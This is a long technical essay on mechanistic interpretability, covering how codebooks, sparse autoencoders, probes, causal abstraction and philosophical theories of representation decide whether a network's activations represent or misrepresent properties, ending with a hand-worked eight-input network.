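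McCoy and colleagues fitted these vectors to the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar. At every layer, they then replaced the model's activations for the varying parts of the input with the formula's output. The model's accuracy dropped by at most 2.36 percentage points. A version that gave all words the same role did worse on every task.

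They also edited the activations. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the formula's vector for "polite" as a description of the object and added the one for "polite" as a description of the subject. The model should then respond as if the economists were polite. Over 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90%. When they edited only the activations at the affected word, changing the word usually worked almost as well, but changing its position worked much less well. Information about structure therefore seems to be spread over many tokens.

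These results satisfy the reader condition better than most probing studies do, because the model itself has to use the formula's output. But they don't show that the formula is the model's own codebook, because the researchers supplied the roles. McCoy and colleagues point out that a set of roles can fit a network perfectly even when the roles make distinctions that the network doesn't. For example, roles that count positions from both ends of a list will fit a network that counts only from the left. Having more roles doesn't guarantee a better fit, though. In their smaller networks, a scheme with 729 roles, which identify each letter's position by its neighbours, did worse than one with 21.

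### Whose dictionary is it?

A sparse autoencoder builds a codebook without being told the concepts. It approximates each activation as

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

where the d's are directions from a learned dictionary and most of the a's are zero. Training usually minimizes the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty on the size of the a's. The network under study plays no part in this beyond supplying the activations, so the dictionary may reflect the training method more than anything the network relies on.

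Reconstruction error is the weakest evidence on this question. A dictionary with one entry for each unit reproduces every activation exactly, and so does one with a separate entry for every prompt. The error also weights all differences between activations equally, whether or not they affect the network's output. Zhang and McCoy fitted the filler-role formula to small recurrent networks that copy or reverse lists. It captured only about 94% of the variance in the activations, but the networks' decoders still gave the right output 99.97% of the time. In the network with 100 codewords, two decoder matrices differed in loss by 15% even though their cosine similarity was 0.996.

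Description length here means the bits for the codebook plus the bits needed to describe the activations with it. It rules out these two trivial dictionaries because neither saves any bits. In the network with 100 codewords, naming the five to seven units in each codeword, out of 50, takes 21 to 27 bits, so the full list takes about 2,300 bits, plus three numbers. The trained network's 10,000 weights take 160,000 bits at 16 bits each. The shorter description gives a 13% higher loss.

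Description length also depends on which kinds of rule one allows. In one experiment, McCoy and colleagues used lists made from 300 nouns, with 12 possible roles. A dictionary with an entry for each combination would need 3,600 vectors, while the filler-role formula needs 312 vectors and the shared matrix W. An ordinary sparse autoencoder cannot represent the fact that "pepper in second place" and "pepper in third place" share a filler, so it could reconstruct the activations well without capturing the rule.

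The most relevant of the three measures is how much the network's loss changes when the dictionary's approximations replace its activations. If the loss rises sharply, the dictionary has left out something the network uses. But more than one dictionary can keep the rise small, since the designed codewords worked as well as the learned ones. Zhang and McCoy also constructed sparse autoencoders from the filler-role formula and report that these perform comparably to ones trained in the usual way.

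An analyst's formula for a network's code can produce output that is easier to decode than the network's own activations. McCoy and colleagues trained decoders to recover a whole sentence from a language model's activation at the final full stop. For complex sentences, the decoders did better with the formula's output than with the real activations they had been trained on. McCoy and colleagues take this to mean that the language models follow the formula imperfectly and that the formula removes the noise.

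How easily people can interpret a dictionary is weak evidence of whether the network uses it. Klindt and colleagues cite an experiment in which people had to spot the word that did not belong in a group. They succeeded 57% of the time when the groups came from the original word vectors and 71% when they came from a sparse code. The sparse code helps analysts, but the network's later layers can use the activations without it.

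A dictionary should therefore be treated as the analyst's until experiments show that the network responds to its entries. Experiments can show this for some entries and not others. In Pythia-70m, for example, only some of the plural features affect the verb.

### Do directions transfer to new contexts?

The direct test of a stable codebook is to learn a direction from one set of sentences and apply it, without refitting, to sentences that differ in vocabulary, structure or topic. Confounds that can distort a probe's results within one dataset are also unlikely to hold in new contexts.

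Zhang and McCoy tested whether changing only the subject of a sentence shifts its vector in the same direction regardless of the other words. They used ModernBERT, a recent relative of BERT, with sentences such as "the actor will see the chef". Shifts for the same change of subject in different sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, so the direction from one occupation to another stayed nearly the same. This is evidence of stability only over a narrow range of contexts, because all the sentences had the same simple structure.

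Other directions don't transfer. Lasri and colleagues found that BERT uses separate encodings of grammatical number for nouns and verbs, so we shouldn't expect a number direction learned from nouns to work on verbs.

A probe can fail in this way even when there is a codebook. In the filler-role example, "cats" as subject occupies the first column of the table and "cats" as object occupies the second. A probe trained to detect cats among subjects would learn nothing about the second column and would fail completely on objects, even though a simple rule generates both. The appropriate test in that case is whether the rule predicts the direction in the new context.

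McCoy and colleagues ran this test by withholding certain combinations when they fitted the formula. For instance, the fitting data included no list with C in third place, although it included lists with C elsewhere and lists with other letters in third place. The networks had been trained on all combinations. If a network stored each combination as a separate entry, the other entries would give no information about the missing ones, and the best strategy for n missing combinations would be to assign the n leftover letters to the n empty places at random. This succeeds with probability 1/n!, or one time in six for three letters.

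In a first check on artificial models with known structure, the method recovered the withheld combinations when the model combined fillers and roles by a rule, and failed when the model stored each combination separately. In trained networks that manipulate lists of letters, accuracy was well above the 1/n! baseline for larger numbers of missing combinations, except in a transformer trained to interleave letters. Accuracy was also well above the baseline for language models' activations at the full stop after a list or sentence.

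This is the strongest evidence here for a codebook that works for cases that weren't used to write it. But for the full-stop activations, McCoy and colleagues trained the decoder that turned the formula's output back into words, so that part of the test doesn't show that the language models use the same code.

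## When an activation represents something, rightly or wrongly

If a codebook holds across contexts, a researcher who finds the activation for "plural" in a sentence with a singular subject could call the activation wrong, and perhaps use it to explain why the model produced the wrong verb. People who ask why a model failed often want this kind of explanation, which neither mutual information nor a probe's score provides.

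### The thin sense and the explanatory sense

Machine learning researchers often call any activation a representation. In this thin sense, even a network with random weights has a representation of every sentence it processes, and none of these representations can be wrong.

Harding wants the sense of "represent" that philosophers of cognitive science use in explanations. It supports statements such as "if the model hadn't represented the keys as plural, it would have written the wrong verb". Such a statement is about a component of the model and doesn't imply that the model as a whole believes anything. Statements of this kind may be false of every network, and Harding allows that talk of models representing linguistic properties could be entirely misleading. In that case, one could still describe a model's outputs for each input and the arithmetic that produces them, but no true description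 at a level between these two would mention nouns or plurals.

Besides information and use, Harding requires that an activation could in principle misrepresent the property. This requirement is hard to capture with information theory alone.

### Information that cannot be false

The philosopher Fred Dretske tried to build a theory of knowledge on Shannon's work in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). Shannon's quantities are averages over many messages, and Dretske needed the content of a single one. On his definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F if and only if

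P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1

Here k is what the receiver already knows. The signal must make it certain that s is F, and the receiver must not have been certain of this before.

Dretske set such a severe requirement because he wanted information to survive a chain of signals. Suppose a probability of 0.9 were enough. A warning light could then make smoke 90% likely, and smoke could make fire 90% likely, while the light made fire only 81% likely. The light would carry information about the smoke, and the smoke about the fire, but the light would carry none about the fire.

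The definition makes false information impossible. A signal that can occur when s isn't F doesn't make it certain that s is F, so it never carried that information. Dretske said false information is not a kind of information, just as decoy ducks are not a kind of duck.

The definition gives odd results for networks. The unit that matches the subject's grammatical number 90% of the time never carries the information that a subject is plural, even for the 450 plural subjects that turn it on. A whole activation carries information too easily. If every prompt has its own activation, the activation for "the keys to the cabinet" makes it certain that the subject is plural, so it carries that information even if the model then writes "is".

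Dretske allowed for error by separating a learning period, in which a state comes to occur only when s is F, from later use, in which it can occur when s is not F. This account fits trained networks poorly, because they also make mistakes throughout training.

### Functions and tasks

Ruth Millikan, in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), started from what a sign is for. In an example she used later, a beaver that senses danger slaps the water with its tail, and the other beavers take cover. The slap means danger because taking cover has helped beavers when there was danger. It would still mean danger even if most slaps were false alarms, as long as the true ones helped often enough to preserve the habit.

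As Harding summarizes Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), a component represents a property if it carries correlational information about the property and this helps explain how the system performs its task function. A task function is a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilized. The correlation may be imperfect. When it fails on a particular input and so causes the system to fail at the task, misrepresentation explains the failure.

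The three accounts disagree about the 90% unit on text where only 50 subjects in 1,000 are plural. In this text, the subject is plural 32% of the time when the unit is on, compared with 5% overall. For Dretske, the unit does not carry the information that the subject is plural. On Shea's account, the increase from 5% to 32% may be enough if it helps explain how the network chooses verbs. On Millikan's account, the unit could mean "plural" even though it is wrong most of the time it is on, if training preserved the network's response to it because of the cases where the subject was plural.

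A network's task is easier to identify than an animal's because training minimizes a known loss. But many models go through pre-training and fine-tuning with different losses, and people also use them for tasks that appear only as examples in the prompt. Harding leaves open which of these should count as the model's task. The choice can decide whether an activation is wrong. For example, people sometimes write "the keys to the cabinet is", so a model that predicts this succeeds if its task is to predict text but fails if its task is to write grammatically.

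### Correcting what BERT takes "waltzes" to be

Harding tests for misrepresentation by correcting the information in an activation and checking whether the model's output improves. To test whether the model uses the information at all, she removes it and checks whether the output gets worse.

Let p be the true answer about property Z for the input x. An intervention a on the activation h(x) is a correction if it moves the prediction of every successful stand-in probe g closer to the truth,

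KL(p ‖ g(a(h(x)))) < KL(p ‖ g(h(x)))

and also meets the control condition from her test for use. The activation misrepresents Z if and only if a correction improves the output, by the task's own measure of quality.

In Harding's hypothetical example, someone has trained BERT further to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this at one layer, she changes the activation so that the probes for part of speech give "noun" a higher probability. If a probe's probability for "noun" rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the KL divergence falls from 2.32 bits to 0.51. The outputs of probes for other properties, such as which word is the subject, should hardly change. If BERT now gives "grammatical" a higher probability, the original activation misrepresented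 the word. If it doesn't, the explanation fails for that layer, though it might hold for another.

One way to find such a change is to follow the gradient of a probe's loss L:

h ← h − α ∇L(p, g(h))

Each step moves the activation a small distance, set by α, in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Harding regards this as only an approximate correction. It uses a single probe, and the formula does not prevent changes to the other properties, so one has to check those separately.

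Adding the vector could also improve BERT's output simply by pushing it towards answering "grammatical". To check for this, the researcher can add the same vector to the activations for sentences that really are ungrammatical and whose nouns the probes already classify correctly. If BERT starts to accept those too, the change probably didn't work by correcting the part of speech.

Misrepresentation also differs from having no representation. If part of speech can't be decoded from a layer for any sentence, the activation for this sentence doesn't misrepresent the part of speech of "waltzes", because nothing at that layer represents parts of speech.

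### Two properties that always coincide

A correction requires knowing which property the activation is about. On sentences about keys, cabinets and doors, "is plural" coincides with "ends in s". Every measure based on correlation gives the two properties the same score, so only new inputs can separate them:

| Subject | Number | Ends in "s" |
|---|---|---|
| key | singular | no |
| keys | plural | yes |
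| bus | singular | yes |
| children | plural | no |

The last two rows test a direction learned from regular nouns. If the direction groups "bus" with "keys", it follows the spelling. If it groups "children" with "keys" and "bus" with "key", it follows number, or at least something closer to number than the final letter is.

Neuroscientists face the same problem. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024) imagine an experiment on how the brain represents the ripeness of apples. If the experimenter uses a variety in which ripe apples tend to be red and unripe ones green, a neural response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. A better experiment uses a variety that can be ripe while still green. When colour is held fixed, the response carries no information about ripeness.

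Pohl and colleagues sort the evidence for a representation along four dimensions:

- **Sensitivity:** the response carries information about the feature, measured as a share of the feature's entropy, I(Z; h) / H(Z).
- **Specificity:** most of the variation in the response comes with changes in the feature.
- **Invariance:** while the feature stays fixed, the response doesn't depend on other features.
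- **Functionality:** the response makes the information available to later processing, including the processing that produces behaviour.

Dividing by the entropy makes datasets with different proportions easier to compare. The unit that is right 90% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.53 on balanced sentences and 0.45 (0.211 bits out of 0.469) when 10% of subjects are plural. Functionality excludes, for instance, a brain area that activity spills into, because activity there would correlate with ripeness but have no part in the decision to eat the apple.

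Features can also depend on each other without being the same. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (2022) gives the example that uncertainty about an image's orientation depends on the image's contrast. A response that represents the uncertainty itself should still track it when contrast stays fixed.

For language models, these measures need a stated class of decoders, as mutual information does, because with an ideal decoder, sensitivity to number would be perfect at every layer, even with spelling held fixed, and there would be no invariance to anything. None of the four dimensions requires that a response could be wrong, so they correspond to Harding's first two criteria but not her third.

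Sometimes a dataset lacks the inputs needed to tell two properties apart. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, discuss a method that learns concepts from pairs of texts that differ in some respects. If every change of sentiment in the data comes with a change of topic, the concept the method learns will match neither sentiment nor topic separately. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetized and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet.

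Interventions show what the downstream part of the model uses the direction for. Moving the activation for "key" along the direction may change the verb and a later pronoun, or it may change the model's answer to a question about the subject's last letter. Interventions don't show which inputs normally set the activation's value along that direction, and those inputs may not match the downstream use.

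Philosophers discuss such mismatches using the example of frogs, which snap at small dark things that move past them. On Millikan's account, the meaning of the frog's visual state depends on what uses that state. The state therefore means food, since snapping has helped frogs only when it caught food. Karen Neander focused instead on what produces the state, and concluded that it means something small, dark and moving.

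A network could have the same kind of mismatch. Suppose its upstream part sets a direction according to whether a noun ends in "s", its downstream part uses that direction to choose a verb, and the network writes "the bus are". The activation is wrong if it means "plural", but if it means "ends in s", it is right and the error is in how the downstream part responds to it. Both descriptions predict the same outputs. Harding accepts that it may be indeterminate which of two properties the activations represent if the properties correlate so strongly in the training data that no one can change the information about one while preserving the information about the other.

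### Matching a network to an algorithm

Harding tests one property at a time, whereas causal abstraction tests a whole hypothesis about how a network computes its answer. The researcher writes down an algorithm, matches each of its variables to a part of the network, and checks whether changing the part has the same effect as changing the variable.

In Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, the main example is a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike in the following sense: either both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm has two intermediate variables:

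- B₁: are the objects in the left pair the same?
- B₂: are the objects in the right pair the same?
- Answer "yes" if B₁ = B₂, and "no" otherwise.

A small network, adapted from one of theirs, solves this for inputs that are 0 or 1. Its first layer has four units:

u₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), u₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), u₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), u₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

The sum d₁ = u₁ + u₂ is 0 if the left pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and d₂ = u₃ + u₄ does the same for the right pair. The rest of the network computes

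y = ReLU(|d₁ − d₂| − 0.99(d₁ + d₂))

and answers "yes" if y is 0. The hypothesis matches B₁ to units u₁ and u₂, and B₂ to units u₃ and u₄.

To test the hypothesis, we run the network on a base input, (0, 0, 1, 1), where both pairs match and the answer is "yes", and on a source input, (0, 1, 1, 1), where the left pair differs. We then copy u₁ and u₂ from the source run into the base run. In the base run, d₁ is now 1, d₂ is 0 and y is 0.01, so the answer changes to "no". Changing B₁ in the algorithm has the same effect. A hypothesis that matched B₁ to u₁ alone would fail this test, because u₁ is 0 in both runs and copying it would leave the answer at "yes".

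Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report how often the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's, a score called interchange intervention accuracy. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement alone doesn't show where a variable is. The hypothesis also has to assign each variable its own block of the network.

In trained networks, the variables seldom correspond to separate units. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network trained on the pairs task, no grouping of units matched the algorithm, but a match appeared after they rotated a layer's activations. Distributed alignment search learns such rotations. It applies an invertible map φ to the base and source activations, replaces some of the base's new coordinates with the source's, and applies φ⁻¹ before the network continues.

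### Errors and the choice of algorithm

An error is easy to define in the pairs algorithm. If the objects in the right pair match but someone sets B₂ to "different", B₂ is wrong, and the answer will be wrong too as long as B₁ is right.

Two errors can cancel out, however. Suppose both pairs match but the network treats both as different. It still correctly answers "yes", but correcting only B₁ would change the answer to "no". Because that correction makes the output worse, Harding's criterion implies that the activation doesn't misrepresent the left pair, which seems wrong. Correcting both variables together, or judging a correction over many inputs, would avoid this problem, but either requires some idea of how the network combines the variables.

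Geiger and colleagues raise a more general difficulty. Suppose a network makes one mistake on the pairs task because it treats one pair of different faces as the same. The algorithm above no longer matches the network perfectly, but an algorithm whose B₂ includes this exception does, and according to that algorithm the network has misrepresented nothing. To call the case an error, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though it fits slightly less well. Geiger and colleagues suggest possible reasons to prefer it, for example that simpler algorithms may predict better, or that the larger system treats the answer as a mistake and tends to correct it. So whether a network can be wrong depends partly on what we want to explain, much as Shea's account depends on the task.

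### Does every algorithm fit every network?

If we allow a map φ between the activations and the algorithm, we have to decide which maps to allow. Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that computes D₁, whether the left pair matches, and directly computes D₂, the final answer. It has no variable for the right pair, but a map can compute B₂ from D₁ and D₂, because the right pair matches exactly when they are equal. Many people would hesitate to say that this circuit implements the algorithm with B₁ and B₂.

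Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with unrestricted maps the problem is completely general. Any algorithm matches any network under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
3. At every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
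4. The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network solves the task.

The assumptions suggest how such a map can work. Each input has its own activation, so the map can in effect look up the input, run the algorithm on it, and store each of the algorithm's variables in its own coordinates. After a swap, the inverse map can return an activation that makes the rest of the network produce the algorithm's answer, because at least one such activation always exists.

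The fifth assumption limits the theorem to algorithms that give the same answers as the network. The theorem shows that, if φ can be anything, swapping activations can't determine which of these algorithms the network uses. It doesn't show that a network that can't add implements addition.

In experiments that went beyond the theorem, Sutter, Minder and colleagues used texts that mention two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then say that Kristi gave something to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. A nonlinear map matched this algorithm to Pythia language models with random weights, reaching 100% interchange intervention accuracy. It could also match the algorithm to trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task. In a small untrained network on the pairs task, the most complex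 map scored over 80%. A powerful map, like a powerful probe, can apparently learn the task by itself.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues also tested the map on names that were not used in training, and it did badly. They conclude that generalization should be central to this kind of analysis, and describe the perfect maps in their theorem as a form of extreme overfitting.

Geiger and colleagues base their reply on the same point. They accept the theorem and are inclined to say that the network implements all these algorithms, since the map gives perfect control over its outputs. But they don't think every such claim explains much. A child who solves the pairs task with shapes and faces by computing B₁ and B₂ should also solve it with arrows pointing up and down, if she can tell up from down. An explanation is useful when it predicts such cases. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which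 variables found with linear maps helped to predict how models behave on variants of a task. The map that failed on new names would not meet this standard.

This is a good reply, but it depends heavily on the choice of test inputs. The nonlinear maps did generalize to new sentences with familiar names, so without the test on new names they would have looked like a discovery about the model.

### Linear maps and parasite features

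Another reply is to allow only linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to think the relevant features are linear. In Pythia-410M, the linear map's accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while a large nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start.

But linear maps can also find matches that aren't there. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a map on Pythia-1b to show that the gender of a subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural, which is false in English. A two-number example shows how this can succeed. Let g be −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and let the model write a plural verb if v is positive. Both subjects are singular, so v is −2 for each:

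| | g | v | p = g | q = v − 2g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the man | −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| the woman | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4 |

The map to p and q is linear and invertible, with v = q + 2p. Copying p from "the woman" into "the man" gives v = 0 + 2 = 2, so the model writes a plural verb. Copying p the other way gives v = −4 − 2 = −6, so the verb stays singular. Each swap has the effect the false hypothesis predicts, although gender never affects the verb in normal operation.

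This resembles the subspace illusion, but here the direction that changes the verb can be one the model really uses for number. The example combines it with an unrelated direction that separates the inputs. In the terms of Sutter, Yao and colleagues, a feature has an input side (the inputs that set its value) and an output side (its effect on the output). A successful swap doesn't show that both sides belong to the same feature.

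Nobody would seriously propose the gender rule, but researchers had proposed the other case as a plausible feature, which makes it more worrying. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might compute whether to carry a one. If so, replacing that value with the value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone could not align this variable consistently, but a rotation followed by a linear map of two coordinates did much better.

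Sutter, Yao and colleagues then checked what these coordinates do in ordinary addition. Removing both lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1%. They caution that other components may compensate for a removal. They also moved activations within the two-dimensional plane and recorded the outputs. Activations from real prompts, with or without a carry, lay in a region where the answer stayed the same, outside the regions where it changed by 10. For grammatical number agreement, by contrast, activations from singular and plural sentences lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

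This gives a practical check on a proposed match. If an activation represents "plural", unmodified activations from plural sentences should lie where the downstream part produces plural verbs. Restricting φ to rotations makes spurious matches harder to find, but a theorem shows that they can exist for rotations too, under stricter assumptions.

### Which evidence supports which claim

Joshi and colleagues sort claims about models with Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which has three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung doesn't establish a claim on the next. Their example is a model that refuses harmful requests:

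| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at a layer predict refusal | One can decode refusal from this layer | The model represents or computes refusal there |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the model's mechanism for refusal, or it works on new kinds of attack |
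| For one harmful request that the model answered, a certain change would have made it refuse | The claim about that request | The same change works for other requests |

They apply the same standard to the descriptions that researchers attach to sparse autoencoder features. A description such as "plural nouns" may predict when a feature is active on new text, but this association doesn't confirm what the feature does in the model. Such descriptions can score well even for features of random structure.

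Harding's claim about "waltzes" is on the highest rung because it concerns what BERT would have answered for this sentence if the activation had been right. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, but for networks this seems too pessimistic about one part of the claim. A researcher can observe the effect of a stated change to the vector by running the same sentence twice and changing only the activation, whereas a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it on the same occasion. Establishing that the change corrected only the part of speech is much harder, since that depends on the probes that stand in for the rest of BERT and on the sentences used to train them.

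## One small network judged by every definition

A network with only eight possible inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs a, b and c are independent fair coin tosses, each recorded as 0 or 1. The hidden layer has two units: unit 1 copies a, unit 2 copies b, and nothing copies c. So

h = (a, b)

The output copies unit 1. The network's task is to report a, and it gets all eight inputs right.

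| Property | Mutual information | Usable information, linear decoders | Does the network use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 bit | 1 bit | Yes |
| b | 1 bit | 1 bit | No |
| a differs from b | 1 bit | 0 bits | No single answer |
| c | 0 bits | 0 bits | No |

### The two information columns

Each of the layer's four possible states comes from two inputs that differ only in c. The state therefore determines a and b, and hence whether they differ, but gives no information about c.

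The linear decoders in the table are logistic, like the linear probes in earlier sections. A large enough weight on unit 1 brings such a decoder's loss on a arbitrarily close to zero, and a large enough weight on unit 2 does the same for b. For "a differs from b", the decoder can do no better than give each answer a probability of one half, as with units A and B in the earlier example.

The word "linear" does not fully determine these figures. Consider decoders that compare a weighted sum with a threshold and output one probability below it and another above it. One of these can separate the state (0, 0) from the other three. In (0, 0), a and b are certainly equal. In the other three states they differ two times out of three, which leaves H(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits of uncertainty. The usable information is then

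1 − ¾ × 0.918 ≈ 0.31 bits

A third kind of linear decoder predicts a number by placing a bell curve of fixed width around a weighted sum. For one version of this decoder, Xu and colleagues prove that usable information equals the amount of variance that linear regression explains. This gives 0 for "a differs from b" and 0.25 nats (0.36 bits) for a. The figure for a is low even though the regression predicts a perfectly, because the bell curve has the same width however good the prediction is. Figures from different families of linear decoders therefore aren't comparable.

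### Does the network use "a differs from b"?

If we replace unit 1 with a fresh coin toss, the output is right only half the time, so the network uses the information about a. If we do the same to unit 2, every output stays correct. The network doesn't use b for this task, even though b scores as well as a in both information columns. The layer has no information about c for the network to use.

The result for "a differs from b" depends on which unit we change. On the input (1, 0, 0), a and b differ. We can make the units equal by setting unit 1 to 0, which changes the output from 1 to 0, or by setting unit 2 to 1, which leaves the output at 1.

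Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, discuss the same problem with a hypothetical example from medicine. Total cholesterol is made up of HDL, which prevents heart disease in their example, and LDL, which causes it. A patient can reach a medium total with high HDL and low LDL, for a 10% chance of heart disease, or with low HDL and high LDL, for an 80% chance. A randomized trial of one treatment would produce a single figure and would not show that another way of reaching the same total might have the opposite effect. They consider the full range of effects the most informative answer available without further information. For the small network, the range is as wide as possible, because changing whether the units differ always changes the output if we do it through unit 1 and never does if we do it through unit 2.

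The ambiguity comes from both the property and the downstream part of the network. If the output were 1 whenever the two units differed, flipping either unit would change the output in the same way. Spirtes and Scheines call such an effect determinate.

Interventional mutual information, which sets a property by coin toss, doesn't resolve the ambiguity here. Suppose a coin decides whether the units should differ, and we adjust unit 1 to match. The output is then wrong half the time. But b is also a fair coin, so the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whichever way our coin lands, and the interventional mutual information is 0 bits. We also get 0 bits if we adjust unit 2 instead. The two methods give different results only when we hold b fixed, with 1 bit through unit 1 and 0 bits through unit 2.

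Harding's control condition can't be met exactly either, because no move between the four states changes whether a and b differ without changing a or b. The most sensible description is that the network uses a. Any effect of changing "a differs from b" then comes from changing a, so the compound property adds nothing to the explanation.

### Inverting unit 1 and its reader

Unit 1 also meets the three conditions for a code. Its pairing with a is the same for all values of b and c, and the output depends on that pairing. A different pairing would also work, because if unit 1 computed 1 − a and the output computed 1 minus unit 1, all eight outputs would stay the same.

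(The earlier proof that a ReLU layer allows only reordering and rescaling doesn't rule this out. It concerned matrices that have to work for every possible vector, whereas here we can add constants and the inputs are only ever 0 or 1.)

If we invert unit 1 without changing how the output is computed, all eight outputs are wrong. Both information measures for *a* remain at 1 bit, because a newly trained decoder learns a negative weight.

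Unit 2 has an equally stable pairing with b, but we can invert it without adjusting anything else because nothing reads it. Unit 2 fails the reader condition, so the network doesn't use it as a code for b.

### A fault on one input

Now suppose the network has a fault that sets unit 1 to 0 instead of 1 on the input (1, 1, 1). Everything else works as before.

| State of the layer | Inputs that produce it | Share with a = 1 | Share with c = 1 |
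|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 000, 001 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (0, 1) | 010, 011, 111 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| (1, 0) | 100, 101 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (1, 1) | 110 | 1 | 0 |

Only the state (0, 1) leaves any uncertainty about a. It occurs for three of the eight inputs, so

I(a; h) = 1 − ⅜ × 0.918 ≈ 0.656 bits

For c, the states (0, 0) and (1, 0) still leave a full bit of uncertainty, (0, 1) leaves 0.918 bits, and (1, 1) leaves none:

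I(c; h) = 1 − (¼ × 1 + ⅜ × 0.918 + ¼ × 1 + ⅛ × 0) ≈ 0.156 bits

The layer now carries information about c even though neither unit copies it. The fault occurs only when c is 1, and it moves the input (1, 1, 1) out of the state (1, 1). The only input left in that state has c = 0, so (1, 1) now implies c = 0. The state (0, 1) has gained an input with c = 1, which makes c = 1 the better guess there. This doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the input already contained the information about c. The layer's total information about the input falls from 2 bits to 1.91.

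Logistic decoders can extract all of the remaining information about a, but only about a third of the information about c:

| Property, after the fault | Mutual information | Usable information, logistic decoders |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.656 bits | 0.656 bits |
| b | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| a differs from b | 0.656 bits | 0.05 bits |
| c | 0.156 bits | 0.05 bits |

For "a differs from b", the fault lowers mutual information from 1 bit to 0.656 but raises usable information from 0 to 0.05. Before the fault, unit 1 alone did not indicate whether a and b differed. Now a and b differ on two of the three inputs that turn unit 1 on, and on two of the five that leave it off. A researcher who saw only the probe's scores might think the faulty network had begun to compute whether a and b differ.

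### Does (0, 1) still mean that a = 0?

By Dretske's definition, the state (0, 1) carried the information that a = 0 before the fault, because it raised the probability of a = 0 from 1/2 to 1. Now it raises the probability only to 2/3, so it no longer carries that information, even on the inputs (0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), where a is 0 and the network gives the correct value for it.

However, a receiver who already knows that c = 0 can rule out the faulty input, and can still be certain from (0, 1) that a = 0. If the receiver knows instead that c = 1, seeing this state leaves the probability that a = 0 at one half.

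Suppes, in *Probability and information*, considered it a mistake to require a probability of 1. If any increase in probability is enough, (0, 1) carries the information that a = 0 whenever it occurs, even on the input (1, 1, 1), where a = 0 is false. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that a notion of information that permits falsehood could connect more directly to representation, which can also be false.

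By Harding's test, the layer misrepresents a on the input (1, 1, 1), where the network outputs 0 instead of 1. Setting unit 1 to 1 and leaving unit 2 alone changes the state to (1, 1) and the output to 1. It also raises the best logistic decoder's probability for the true value of a from 1/3 to 1, so the decoder's KL divergence from the truth falls from 1.58 bits to 0. This meets the test because correcting what the layer carries about a also corrects the output.

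No change to the downstream part could have fixed this output without breaking others, because three inputs share the state (0, 1) and a = 0 is the right answer for two of them. An ideal decoder would also output 0 for that state and, like the network, be right on seven of the eight inputs. Setting unit 1 to 1 corrects the output only because we know the true input. Doing so every time the state was (0, 1) would fix one output and break two.

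The correction isn't perfectly selective, because changing unit 1 but not unit 2 also changes whether the two differ, and an ideal decoder would now wrongly conclude that c = 0. Harding's control condition covers only properties that a plausible stand-in for the downstream part can decode. The downstream part here is linear, so the natural stand-ins are linear probes, which do barely better than guessing on both properties. The condition therefore doesn't cover them, but with unrestricted probes it would, and the correction would fail.

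The result also depends on the task. Suppose the network's task were to output a, except when all three inputs are 1, when it should output 0. Then it would make no mistakes, and the same change to unit 1 would make its output worse. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that including the task in the criteria for representation, as Harding does, makes claims about representation much less general. It also drops the misrepresentation requirement because, in its view, representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves.

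The small network partly supports the objection about generality, because unit 1 responds to the inputs identically under both tasks. But anyone who wants the network to output the value of *a* needs to know which part to repair, and "unit 1 is wrong about *a* on this input" identifies that part.

### What eight inputs leave out

Every figure above comes from listing all the inputs, which nobody can do for a language model. We have to estimate mutual information from samples instead, and Xu and colleagues describe how poor these estimates can be in high dimensions. One popular estimator can never exceed the logarithm of the number of examples in a batch, so with 1,024 examples its estimate is at most 10 bits, however much information there is. The variance of another estimator grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information.

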